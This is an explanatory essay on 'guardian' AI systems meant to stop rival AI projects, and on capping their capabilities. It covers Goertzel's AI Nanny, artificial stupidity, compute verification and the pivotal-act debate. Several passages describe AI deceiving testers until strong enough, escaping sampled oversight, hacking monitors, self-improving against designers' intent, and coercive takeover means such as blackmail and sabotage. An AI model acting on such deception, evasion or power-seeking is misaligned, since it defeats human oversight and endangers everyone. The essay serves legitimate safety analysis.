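# Capability caps on a guardian AI that must outmatch every rival

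## What is a capped guardian AI?

A guardian AI is an AI system that has the task of preventing other people from building dangerous AI, and the means to do it. Those means might include surveillance, control over the world's computers, or force. A capped guardian is one that its builders deliberately keep less capable than they could make it. This capability cap may limit what the system can do or how it becomes more capable over time.

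The case for building a guardian AI starts from a fear of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. People who share this fear often expect each generation of AI to design a more intelligent one until superintelligence arrives. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, calls the resulting rapid increase in intelligence a singularity. If any project starts this process before someone knows how to make the result safe, careful work in all the other laboratories will not help. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) separates local solutions, which make one particular AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. A guardian is a global solution, and the cap is a local solution applied to the guardian itself.

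### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, gave an early and fairly detailed version of the idea in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011). He proposed a "mildly superhuman" system that would protect people from their own technology for a while and then step aside. He later published an academic version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), in a journal symposium on David Chalmers's work.

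Goertzel settled on a limited guardian with some reluctance, after rejecting three alternatives. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested that societies give up only the most dangerous lines of research, but Goertzel thought regulators were too slow and too unsophisticated to enforce such a fine distinction. The computer scientist Bill Joy wanted to halt technology more broadly. Goertzel thought China and Russia would probably see an opportunity if the United States stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, hoped to go straight to a superintelligence that would keep human-friendly goals however often it rewrote itself. Goertzel answered that nobody has any idea how to build one.

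The design has a list of powers and a list of goals. The powers are

- general intelligence "somewhat above the human level";
- connections to surveillance systems all over the world, both online and in physical space;
- control of a very large force of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings;
- an architecture with explicit goals, which picks whatever actions it calculates will serve those goals best.

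The guardian's goals include strong inhibitions against modifying its preprogrammed goals and against rapidly modifying its general intelligence. It should also avoid actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. It should help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic resources. It should stay open to thoughtful humans who suggest that it has misread its instructions, and it should cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Finally, it should stop anyone from developing a technology that could keep it from achieving the rest of these goals.

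That last mandate leads the guardian to block rival AIs, because a strong rival could stop it from carrying out its other goals. For the same reason, it would also block many other things, including any weapon that could disable it. Goertzel did not list preventing superintelligence as a separate mandate.

Goertzel limits the guardian's intelligence but leaves its physical reach almost unlimited. A system with those robots and cameras would be extremely powerful even if it were no smarter than a competent civil servant.

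### The five premises

Goertzel rests the proposal on five premises, and he says himself which kind each one is.

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology, even if they want to. (Empirical.)
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources. (Empirical.)
3. As technology advances, humans increasingly lack the ability to monitor its development worldwide and to forestall radically dangerous events. (Empirical.)
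4. Building an AI Nanny is significantly less difficult than building a technology that would, with predictably high probability, launch a full-scale positive singularity. (Empirical.)
5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. (Normative.)

He thinks all four empirical premises are likely, though not certain. He therefore concludes only that trying to build a guardian is probably a good idea. He treats whether anyone would succeed as a separate question, but thinks success is plausible.

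The premises do different jobs. If technology will not stop, if it arms ever smaller groups, and if humans cannot keep watch, then something other than humans had better keep watch. The claim about difficulty explains why that something should be a limited guardian rather than a benevolent superintelligence. The normative premise makes the arrangement temporary. (The abstract of Goertzel's 2012 article also mentions a guardian that would hold off the singularity for ever. Anyone who accepts the normative premise has a reason to reject that version.)

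Goertzel's first premise, that nobody can halt technology, may well be true, but it doesn't establish that the world needs his guardian, because slowing a technology is easier than halting it. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group accepts that people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether. It recommends a slowdown that the United States and China would each verify, with much greater openness from AI companies. If such a deal could work, the world would not need the guardian, even though nobody had halted technology. The argument therefore requires a stronger premise, that nobody can slow dangerous development enough by ordinary political means. That may also be true. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that it is good to recommend the right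 policy even to an audience that will probably not listen.

Goertzel himself sides with the pessimists in his recent *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*. He doubts that anyone could verify a pause, because he expects advanced AI to run eventually on scattered, ordinary machines instead of a few giant data centres that inspectors can find. He now argues for open and decentralised development. A guardian would also have trouble finding projects on scattered machines, unless it were much better at searching than the inspectors.

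When critics say that the guardian's surveillance network would be too hard to build, Goertzel replies that surveillance technology is already advancing very fast. His reply is compatible with the premise that humans are losing the ability to monitor, but only if the difficulty lies in understanding what the cameras and network logs show. On that reading, the guardian's main contribution is interpretation, and the intelligence it needs depends on how hard its rivals' work is to recognise.

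Most early criticism targeted the claim that a guardian is easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, presented Goertzel's design to readers who had thought about Yudkowsky's alternative for years. Vladimir Nesov thought the guardian would be even harder to build, because the usual problems of giving an AI good goals apply with similar strength and this AI must also carry out a specific wish. Another reader, jimrandomh, thought a time-limited ban on self-improvement was probably a good safeguard during development and testing, but that building an AI with capped intelligence and full control of the world would still involve most of the difficulty of building a fully safe one. Turchin and colleagues report a similar objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who held that a safe AI Nanny would require solutions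 to almost all the safety problems of self-improving AI.

Goertzel had already heard a version of this and found it "wholly implausible". He says that keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically rewrites itself is a hard philosophical and technical problem, and that making something massively more intelligent than oneself involves a nearly irreducible uncertainty. He sees a guardian as only a very large and very difficult engineering project. Both sides are partly right. The builders of a guardian that does not rewrite itself avoid the problem of goals that drift through rewriting, but they still have to write down the right goals to begin with, and a phrase such as "actions a strong majority would oppose" leaves a great deal unspecified. How much easier a guardian is to build depends on how much of the total difficulty comes from each problem, which nobody in the exchange tried to estimate.

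### How mild is "mildly superhuman"?

Goertzel wants a guardian AI with intelligence above the human level "but not too dramatically so", perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes.

The gap between humans and apes seems too large to call mild. Humans decide where apes live and whether their species survives, and no ape understands how. Chalmers distinguishes AI that is merely more intelligent than humans from AI that is as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. An AI that stood to us as we stand to chimpanzees would fall short of the second level, but it would still seem to meet the ordinary definition of superintelligence, since it would far exceed the best humans in nearly all fields. Turchin and colleagues likewise classify Goertzel's guardian as "some form of superintelligence" and expect it to raise exactly the same control problems as any other strong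 AI.

Why did he choose so large a gap? One of his replies to critics suggests an answer. Asked how the guardian would recognise and stop a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel asks the reader to imagine a highly intelligent person who supervises a room full of chimps at their creative projects. The reply works because the gap is enormous. Shrink it to the distance between a good detective and a good criminal, and the supervisor will sometimes miss things. The safety of the design thus pulls the guardian's intelligence down towards ours, and its task pulls the same quantity up. (The analogy is generous to the guardian in another way. Chimps do not build machines that help them outwit the supervisor, and a rival AI project consists of people doing more or less that.)

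### Three kinds of cap

Goertzel's design combines two limits that are easy to run together, and later writers added another.

A level cap sets a maximum overall ability. Under Goertzel's cap, for example, the guardian's general intelligence stays "somewhat above the human level" whatever happens in the world.

A growth cap forbids or slows self-improvement, however capable the system already is. Turchin and colleagues include such a cap in their definition of an AI Nanny, a "non-self-improving" system of global control.

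A scope cap allows an AI great ability in some fields and little in others. The same authors describe one example, an "AI police" made up of a network of narrow AIs that could detect and control self-improving systems without being generally intelligent.

A limit on a guardian's duties is different from any of these. A night watchman AI that polices a single offence and otherwise leaves people alone might still be free to improve itself indefinitely, in which case it would have no capability cap.

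Capping an AI's level of ability is different from capping its growth. A system under a level cap could rewrite itself freely until it reached the ceiling, while a system under a growth cap could start far above any human and stay there. Banning self-improvement also doesn't ensure that a system stays weak. Turchin and colleagues cite Kaj Sotala's point that an AI that never improves itself might still gain a decisive advantage over everyone else if it is good enough at designing weapons or at military and political planning. They add that a human-like mind could get most of its power from fast hardware.

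The wording of a growth cap also matters. Goertzel's design inhibits *rapid* modification of general intelligence, so it seems to permit slow modification. Suppose, artificially, that intelligence had a unit and that the guardian gained 1 per cent a year. It would be about seven times as intelligent after its two centuries of operation. It is hard to tell from Goertzel's text whether this growth would breach the design or is an intended feature of it.

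### A fixed limit and a moving standard

Effective compute helps in comparing a guardian with its rivals. It is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is the amount of capability that a given quantity of computation yields. Algorithmic efficiency rises as researchers find better methods. A laboratory that doubles its algorithmic efficiency while keeping the same chips doubles its effective compute, and customs checks on hardware would not detect the change.

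Here is an example with invented numbers, using effective compute as a crude proxy for ability. A guardian has a level cap of 100 units and is exactly at that cap. Its strongest rival has 40 units and a fixed stock of chips, but the rival's methods double in efficiency every two years.

- Today: guardian 100, rival 40. The guardian respects its cap and can do its job.
- In two years: guardian 100, rival 80. The guardian respects its cap and can still do its job.
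- In four years: guardian 100, rival 160. The guardian respects its cap and can no longer do its job.

A capped guardian can fall behind without any internal fault, because its cap is fixed while its task is to stay ahead of the strongest rival, however capable that rival becomes. A growth cap creates the same problem unless it lets the guardian grow at least as fast as the rival. A scope cap limits the problem to particular fields, such as detection, where the guardian's skill must keep pace with its rivals' skill at concealment.

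The example assumes that the rival grows undisturbed, but a working guardian would intervene. If the guardian suppressed every rival at 40 units, a cap of 100 would always be enough. Goertzel relies on roughly this, but acknowledges that someone might sneak past the guardian's defences and create a comparably powerful AI. The cap therefore conflicts with the guardian's task when the guardian fails to notice rival projects, and the conflict matters more the more projects it misses and the longer they go unnoticed.

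Chalmers worries that a guardian might never be ahead of its rivals. He argues that a guardian is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because it needs everything the ordinary system needs and its special function too. So by the time someone has built a guardian at level *n*, an ordinary AI at level *n* + 1 will probably exist, and the guardian will already be obsolete. This is compatible with Goertzel's claim about difficulty, because a guardian could be easier to build than a safe superintelligence but harder to build than the unsafe rival it has to beat.

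The argument can fail because it assumes that several projects are close to the frontier. If the leading project is three years ahead and the extra work takes one year, it still finishes the guardian first. Chalmers considers a similar case, a worldwide effort with far more resources than any competitor, but he doubts that such coordination is feasible and notes that a single breakaway project could ruin it.

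Turchin and colleagues hope that a guardian weaker than Goertzel's might find a "Goldilocks' path" by being strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for humans to control. Progress by undetected rivals raises the minimum capability the guardian needs, while the maximum safe capability rises only as people learn to control more capable systems. If the minimum ever exceeds the maximum, no cap will be both safe and sufficient.

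## What safety does a cap buy?

A cap reduces a guardian AI's lead over rival projects, so the builders should expect a good deal of safety in return. There are decent reasons to think they would get some.

People can check a weak system more easily than a strong one. *Option control*, an essay on limiting what an AI is able to do, separates two ways an AI's plan for seizing power might exceed human abilities. Humans might be unable to think of the plan in advance, or unable to recognise it while the AI carries it out. If a system can't make either kind of plan, its testers can list the ways it might misbehave and block them, although the list could still be too long to finish. The essay is quite pessimistic about whether humans with only weak AI helpers could do the same for a superintelligence.

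A sufficiently weak system would also be unable to deceive its testers. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) recounts an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a malicious AI that understands it is being watched has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop. Bostrom calls the moment when it first understands this "the conception of deception", and observers have their last chance to see its real intentions just before then. A system capped below that point would be honest in tests because it would not understand the benefit of deception. But ordinary humans understand the benefit of behaving well while they are watched, so a guardian somewhat above the human level would understand it too.

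Tests also go out of date. If a system rewrites itself every week, last month's results describe a program that no longer exists. A system under a growth cap stays roughly as it was when people tested it, and a system under a level cap can change only to a limited extent. Under either cap, fewer of the system's later actions should fall outside the range that the testers examined.

Finally, a system that never redesigns itself doesn't need goals that survive redesign. This is the main reason Goertzel thinks a guardian is much easier to build than a self-improving friendly AI. He expects little trouble in turning an AI into a guardian if its designers write its goals into the program as explicit parts, as in his own OpenCog project. But he concedes that the problem might be more serious if they closely copy the architecture of the brain and only weakly understand what goes on inside. This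 caveat matters more now than it did in 2011, because developers now produce the leading AI systems by training neural networks. These systems don't copy the brain closely, but nobody can find their goals by reading the code either, and *Option control* describes current machine-learning systems as "quite opaque". By Goertzel's test, they look more like the harder, brain-copying case.

Goertzel's comparison is also a little unfair to the alternative. He admits that his guardian "would not be a risk-free endeavor", yet he compares it with an AI that has a "predictably high probability" of bringing about a good singularity. Almost any system is easier to build if it can be less reliable. If both systems had to be equally reliable, the guardian's only advantage would come from its limits.

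### Is a guardian "FAI-complete"?

Muehlhauser and Salamon thought that this advantage was small. In 2012 they called a "Nanny AI" "FAI-complete, or nearly so" (FAI stands for friendly AI). In computer science, a problem is complete for a class of problems if a solution to it would yield solutions to all the others. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, for example, treat the Turing test as "AI-complete", because an examiner could turn any problem that humans can solve into a question in the test. If a guardian is FAI-complete, its builders must solve every problem of fully friendly AI first, so they might as well build the friendly AI.

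The objection rests on two claims. The first is that a guardian needs precise goals, because a powerful system may follow its instructions in ways their writers did not intend. The second is that those goals must remain stable when the system modifies itself.

A growth cap removes only the need for stability, and only if the cap holds. It may not hold, since *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) warns that an AI might try to improve itself to achieve its goals more effectively, even if its designers never intended this. Goertzel's version also allows slow changes, which could still destabilize the guardian's goals. The stability problem returns at the end of the guardian's term, when it must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI that somebody has made friendly. Goertzel would probably accept that, since people would have had up to 200 years to work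 on the problem.

A level cap reduces both risks but eliminates neither. A system that can rewrite itself only up to a ceiling has fewer opportunities to lose its goals along the way. It is also worse at finding perverse ways to satisfy a loose instruction. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a machine tasked with satisfying human preferences as fully as possible, which modifies people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to supply. Nobody today knows how to do this to eight billion people, and a machine near the human level probably wouldn't either, though it might still be very good at changing what people want through advertising.

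A scope cap helps most with precision. An AI that only estimates how many chips a building contains does not need a theory of human welfare. A scope cap would also help with stability if it excluded skill in designing AI, but a guardian has to understand AI design well enough to recognise a dangerous project. The website Keep The Future Human recommends combining narrow systems so that no part comes close to general intelligence and people can monitor how the parts work together. It also expects the whole to be "highly general and highly capable". Capping every part therefore does not cap the whole, and the instructions for the whole need as much care as ever.

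"FAI-complete" therefore seems too strong for a guardian under a working growth cap. Someone could solve the precision problem and build the guardian without knowing how to keep a self-improving AI friendly. "Nearly so" is harder to dismiss, because precision may be most of the work. Goertzel adds unnecessary work by giving his guardian several ambitious goals besides blocking dangerous technology, each of which raises questions about what people want and who should decide. A guardian that enforced a single prohibition would need fewer definitions, but it would still need some account of everything else that matters, if only to avoid harming it during enforcement.

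Goertzel agrees that imprecise goals are a tough problem with no perfect solution. As a safeguard, he gives the guardian the goal of staying open to the suggestion that it has misread its instructions, but he admits that it might misread this goal too. He then asks whether the alternatives are any better. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) also doubt that any method could guarantee the friendliness of an advanced AI. If they are right, a demand for guaranteed safety rules out every advanced AI, not just guardians. This is a reasonable reply to a demand for certainty, but it doesn't show that a guardian with roughly specified goals is safe enough to run the world.

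### Stunting and artificial stupidity

Bostrom discussed caps in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name "stunting". *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises stunting as limiting an AI's abilities or the information it receives. It is difficult to stunt an AI enough to make it safe while leaving it useful. Withholding information may not work for long, since a strong AI can infer a lot from a little.

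The post adds that an unconstrained AI could overtake a stunted one. That would be unfortunate if the stunted AI did medical research, but a guardian that was overtaken would have failed completely. One commenter proposed a detailed scheme to prevent the AI from ever learning about certain taboo subjects, including computers, chip design and structured programming languages. The commenter thought such an AI would excel as a service robot, and it might, but it would be hopeless as a guardian because a guardian has to inspect chips and programs.

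Trazzi and Yampolskiy go further with "artificial stupidity", which would hold a general AI at or below the ability of an average person, starting with limits on its hardware. They estimate that the brain can store at most 10¹⁵ bits but would allow an AI far less, because it might store knowledge more compactly. They consider anything above 10 Gb unsafe, since roughly that much would hold the compressed text of the English Wikipedia. The AI's working memory would contain only two or three pointers to its long-term memory. It would also take longer over more complex choices, as people do.

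These limits on resources don't set a fixed level of intelligence. Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that a machine with more efficient algorithms might get more from each operation than the brain does, so a cap on operations per second is not enough. Builders also can't simply tell the AI to be no better than a human. To specify human limits completely, they would have to know which questions a person could answer in a given time and what answers the person would probably give. The paper argues that this is at least as hard as passing the Turing test in general.

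The proposal also includes giving the AI some human biases. An AI subject to the planning fallacy, the human tendency to plan too optimistically, would fail at a takeover because it planned badly. One with functional fixedness would use objects only as people normally use them, so it would not hack anything. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching, so it would behave well even when no one was.

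Each of these limits would make an AI a worse guardian. An AI that can't plan a takeover can't plan a raid on a hidden laboratory either, and one that never imagines unusual uses for objects would miss many of an inventive rival's plans. Trazzi and Yampolskiy were not designing a guardian, but they acknowledge drawbacks for other purposes too. A system this constrained might not be generally intelligent. A ban on self-improvement might be very difficult to enforce, and might conflict with corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from humans. The proposal covers only AI that emulates the brain with neural networks, and it offers no route to a safe superintelligence. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) nevertheless treats artificial stupidity as one of two competing long-term paradigms for AI safety.

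A guardian capped at the human level might make up for its limited ability by running many copies, since a million tireless inspectors would be useful even if each was rather ordinary. But Bostrom counts a large group of lesser minds as a form of superintelligence if the group as a whole vastly outperforms any current system across many general fields. Capping each copy may therefore do very little to limit what a million copies can do together.

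### A guardian that never improves itself

Suppose a guardian is somewhat more intelligent than any human and controls surveillance systems and robots all over the world. If its growth cap works perfectly, so that it never improves itself, is it safe?

Two thought experiments help sort the guardian's dangers by source. If the guardian had a much less intelligent mind but kept its robots and cameras, any remaining danger would come from the power people have given it. If it kept its current mind but lost the equipment, any remaining danger would come from its intelligence.

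| Danger | Duller mind, same equipment | Same mind, no equipment |
|---|---|---|
| It acts on a misread instruction across the world | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| A fault does damage before anyone can react | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| Somebody steals the controls | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| It deceives its inspectors | Mostly disappears | Remains |
| It devises a plan that no human would have thought of | Mostly disappears | Remains, but is harder to carry out |

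Unintelligent systems with too much power have already caused harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in the stock market to which rapid automated trading contributed, and deaths from malfunctioning automatic defence systems. These systems had permission to act, and in the flash crash the trading programs acted faster than their supervisors could respond. A guardian with robots on every continent would have permission to do far more.

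The risk that someone steals the guardian's controls doesn't depend on its intelligence either. Critics asked Goertzel whether the developers might secretly build in an override that made the guardian obey only them. He answered that they would have good reason not to, because people who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password. That is more a reason to avoid suspicion than a reason not to build an override. His other suggestion, an open and international development process, seems more promising, but it wouldn't stop someone from stealing the controls later.

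The equipment also undermines the safety that a cap on intelligence was supposed to provide. *Option control* treats an agent's options as depending on both its capabilities and its environment. If together these never give an AI a way to take over, its motives don't affect the risk of takeover. A level cap reduces the guardian's options by making it less capable, but giving it a robot army increases them again.

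Low ability could make an AI safer by forcing it to take more steps to escape. In an example from the essay, overseers check one action in every thousand, and an AI can escape by taking five bad actions. Its chance of doing so without a check on any of the five is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5 per cent. If a weaker AI needed a thousand bad actions, that chance would fall to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The overseers would probably check at least one of them, although they might still respond too late if the AI acted quickly. But a guardian that already commands the robots needs very few steps, however modest its intelligence.

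Testing suffers as well. Goertzel sensibly wants people to get a feel for the guardian before "giving it too much power". Handing over the robots one city at a time would expose many honest mistakes, but it would not show how the guardian behaves when nobody can stop it, because somebody still could until the last stage. Goertzel says only "Oops" about the possibility that a person notices a fatal flaw soon after the guardian takes charge, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

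A limit on the guardian's intelligence can't remove the dangers that come from its equipment, so its builders would have to limit the equipment too. They might put each country's robots under separate human command, or let the guardian find rival projects but leave the use of force to people. Either arrangement would make a faulty guardian easier to stop, but it would also make a sound guardian slower and easier to obstruct. A guardian that still had to stop every rival would then need more intelligence to make up for the lost power.

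## How capable must a guardian be to stop every rival?

A police force that may enter any building needs fewer brilliant detectives than one that has to work from the street. Similarly, how intelligent a guardian AI must be depends on what else people give it. To stop a rival project, the guardian has to

1. find the project,
2. recognise that it is dangerous,
3. decide what to do while there is still time, and
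4. stop it.

A failure at any step lets the project through, but intelligence matters much more at some steps than at others.

### Finding a project

Big AI projects are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts. It also cites an estimate that the world has only about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. Human inspectors could visit that many sites without help from a superhuman AI.

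In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Small data centres look more like ordinary buildings, of which there are a great many. The paper also reports that the research organisation Epoch AI used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. A million chips would fill about a hundred 10-megawatt facilities, the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

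A more intelligent guardian would learn more from sales records, building permits and electricity bills, and might well trace chips that Epoch could not. But it can't draw conclusions from evidence that nobody collected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that current methods would struggle to find underwater data centres, other well-hidden sites with strong security, and training spread over many small clusters. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), which considers looking for their heat, sound and appearance, nobody had seriously investigated whether underwater data centres are detectable. A state might also avoid the electricity grid by using its own reactor, since those on some aircraft carriers already produce up to a few hundred megawatts. A well-placed hydrophone would probably help the guardian find an underwater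 project like that more than extra intelligence would, although intelligence would help it decide where to put the hydrophone.

### Recognising that it is dangerous

Suppose the guardian has found some chips. It still has to work out what their owners are doing with them.

A guardian would have very little evidence with which to detect a rival's early research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed around half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower, and Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". He adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a project that wants to reach the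 frontier must eventually use more chips and become easier to detect, though by then the guardian has less time to stop it.

The amount of computation a large facility uses doesn't show whether its research is dangerous either. If a leading AI company claimed to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computation on weather simulations, inspectors would have reason to doubt it, but the claim might be true. Somebody has to read the code and distinguish a new training method from a routine repair. Scher suggests that AI systems could screen the code at high-risk organisations, provided that they are competent, resist manipulation and don't sabotage the work. He deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban, but a guardian would have to apply some definition of dangerous research to every case.

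Intelligence probably contributes most at this step, but the guardian still needs legal authority to get hold of the code. Scher's other suggestions include search warrants, interviews with researchers and rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on those of an American financial regulator that has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant inside a secret laboratory can make it easy to learn what would otherwise be very hard to infer.

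### Deciding and acting in time

The time a guardian has to stop a rival depends on the rival. There is time to obtain a warrant during a three-month training run, but the guardian might have only an hour to stop a finished system that can copy itself to other machines.

A fast guardian could assess the evidence in minutes, but its speed is wasted if it must wait for permission. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve each search, in which case the guardian could act only as fast as the judge. Letting the guardian act without approval would save time but remove a check on its mistakes. Intelligence also can't remove real ambiguity in the evidence, so a guardian that waits for certainty may act too late.

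Stopping a project is easy where the authorities cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. An operator of ordinary intelligence can do that. If the facility belongs to a government that refuses, the guardian needs either force or some substitute for it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch lists several substitutes that people have in mind:

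- hacking competitors and destroying their data;
- sending tiny robots to destroy hardware without directly hurting anyone;
- running mass media campaigns to get competitors shut down by law;
- demonstrating a powerful weapon and threatening to use it.

A sufficiently intelligent guardian might stop every rival without an army, by using hacking, sabotage, mass persuasion and blackmail. But a capability cap is supposed to withhold those dangerous abilities, and a guardian with less legal power and force needs them more.

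Goertzel concedes that his guardian would require a world government, "sort of". Either one party would install it without asking anybody else, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do today. He thinks both are conceivable, and expects cooperation to become easier once leaders understand the risks. The two routes require different guardians, because one that the great powers jointly support can rely on their police, while one that a single party imposes has to overcome them.

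### Who is in the room with the chimps?

One participant in an online discussion of guardians argued that a guardian's sensors and actuators (the parts that act on the world) would be much harder to supply than its mind. This seems right for finding and stopping rival projects, but less so for recognising them.

Goertzel takes the sensors and actuators for granted when he compares his guardian to a person supervising a room full of chimps. Because the chimps are in a room, their supervisor can see all of them and can presumably lock the door. A person supervising every wild chimp in central Africa from a desk would have the same advantage in intelligence but would miss nearly everything the chimps did.

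Suppose that a rival project has an AI assistant only slightly less capable than the guardian, though its human members may be far less capable. The assistant could list the signs that inspectors look for and suggest how to avoid them, perhaps by dividing the chips among small sites, buying them through front companies and giving the work a dull explanation. It only has to help the project stay hidden until the project has built an AI more intelligent than the guardian.

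Goertzel hypothesized a guardian significantly smarter than *people*, which was a natural comparison to make in 2011. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. He notes that they are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, though people would object less to close monitoring of them. Goertzel could reply that the guardian would never let a rival have such a good assistant. That would restore the analogy, but only if the guardian kept all other AI far below its own level, including AI in ordinary commercial use. A guardian as far above humans as humans are above apes would not be far enough ahead if everyone else's software were nearly as capable.

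### Yudkowsky's argument against weak guardians

Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) that no guardian weak enough to be safe could stop every rival. His argument rests on four premises.

- *Others will catch up.* AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. Two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, he expects five others to be able to as well. If all the large actors held back, they would only delay this.
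- *Somebody has to stop them.* A harmless AI doesn't help if a less careful laboratory destroys the world six months later. Yudkowsky observes that a sponge is harmless too. The careful project needs a "pivotal act", one large action that prevents everyone else from building a catastrophic AI.
- *Present human means are not enough.* The people who would have to stop don't want to, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them.
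- *Whatever makes up the difference is dangerous.* An AI that succeeds where its makers could not must be able to do things that they could not have worked out for themselves. Nothing with that much power over the world is safe merely because it is weak.

A guardian therefore cannot be passively safe, sufficient for the task and irreplaceable by present human means all at once. If it is passively safe and sufficient, a determined group of humans could apparently have done the job without it.

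Yudkowsky argues that weakness can't be what makes a guardian safe, but he doesn't claim that a safe guardian is impossible in principle. He compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its engineers maintain the right conditions. A level cap might still reduce the damage from some mistakes, but the guardian's builders would also have to get its goals right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of the power a guardian would need is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying all the graphics processing units that developers use to train AI. He imagines tiny machines that hunt down these chips all over a very complicated world. He says he does not advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required.

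As a yardstick, burning every chip requires an enormous ability to find and stop rivals but almost no ability to recognise them, since the machine doesn't have to identify what each chip is for. A guardian that spared the chips in hospitals would need less destructive force and much better judgement. One comment on Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes something similar. An AI would help to build detailed simulations of the brains of excellent human thinkers, and thousands of fast copies would then watch the world's AI projects and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would take far less destruction than burning every chip, but it is hardly a weak act, because somebody would first have to build an AI that could invent brain emulation.

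Yudkowsky's last premise also seems to assume that humans lack ideas, when sometimes they lack only staff. Reviewing every code change in a thousand laboratories each day would take a huge number of experts, but no single review would require superhuman ability. A fairly modest AI might do this work without being able to plan a takeover. However, it would be useless until the laboratories gave it access to their code, and on Yudkowsky's account their refusal is the original problem. Such a weak guardian could help enforce an agreement once it was signed, but couldn't make anyone sign it.

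### Which premise do the critics deny?

Critch agrees that other projects would eventually build an unsafe AI if the world allowed them to, and he thinks Yudkowsky is right that no weak act would prevent it. But he denies that the first project must therefore stop them by force. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities long before it has a very powerful AI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they can help bring about regulation. Human means could therefore become adequate even if they are inadequate now.

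One reader replied that advocates of pivotal acts had considered this possibility but were much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions. The real disagreement is probably about whether those institutions can be persuaded. If governments would act on good evidence, they could supply most of the authority and force, and the guardian could be much weaker.

Critch also thinks that even planning a pivotal act does harm. Other laboratories would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. A guardian's builders would then be speeding up the rivals it has to beat. Critch favours tools that could destroy hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan them.

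His alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each contribute part of the change. As a simplified example, he describes an "AI immune system" with a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. His questions are fair, because although dividing the work among many institutions makes any one of them less likely to seize control, somebody must still find, recognise and stop each rogue AI.

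Other readers of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* discussed whether a rogue AI could hack the detector. One argued that engineers can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack, with code that nobody can change, several computers that check one another and very few inputs. Another answered that a detector of rogue AI could hardly be built that way, because it would need to take in a lot of information from unsafe machines, process it in complicated ways and receive regular updates. The second reader seems right, at least about the task of recognising a rogue AI. A simple, fixed device can reliably cut the power once it gets the order, but a system that can recognise new kinds of danger will probably give attackers more ways in.

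Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, rejects the idea that a single pivotal act is necessary. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that safe AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing safety research, demonstrating the risks convincingly and taking up opportunities that an unsafe AI would otherwise use to grow. He adds that a laboratory strong enough to impose limits on everyone's computers could impose anything else, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat.

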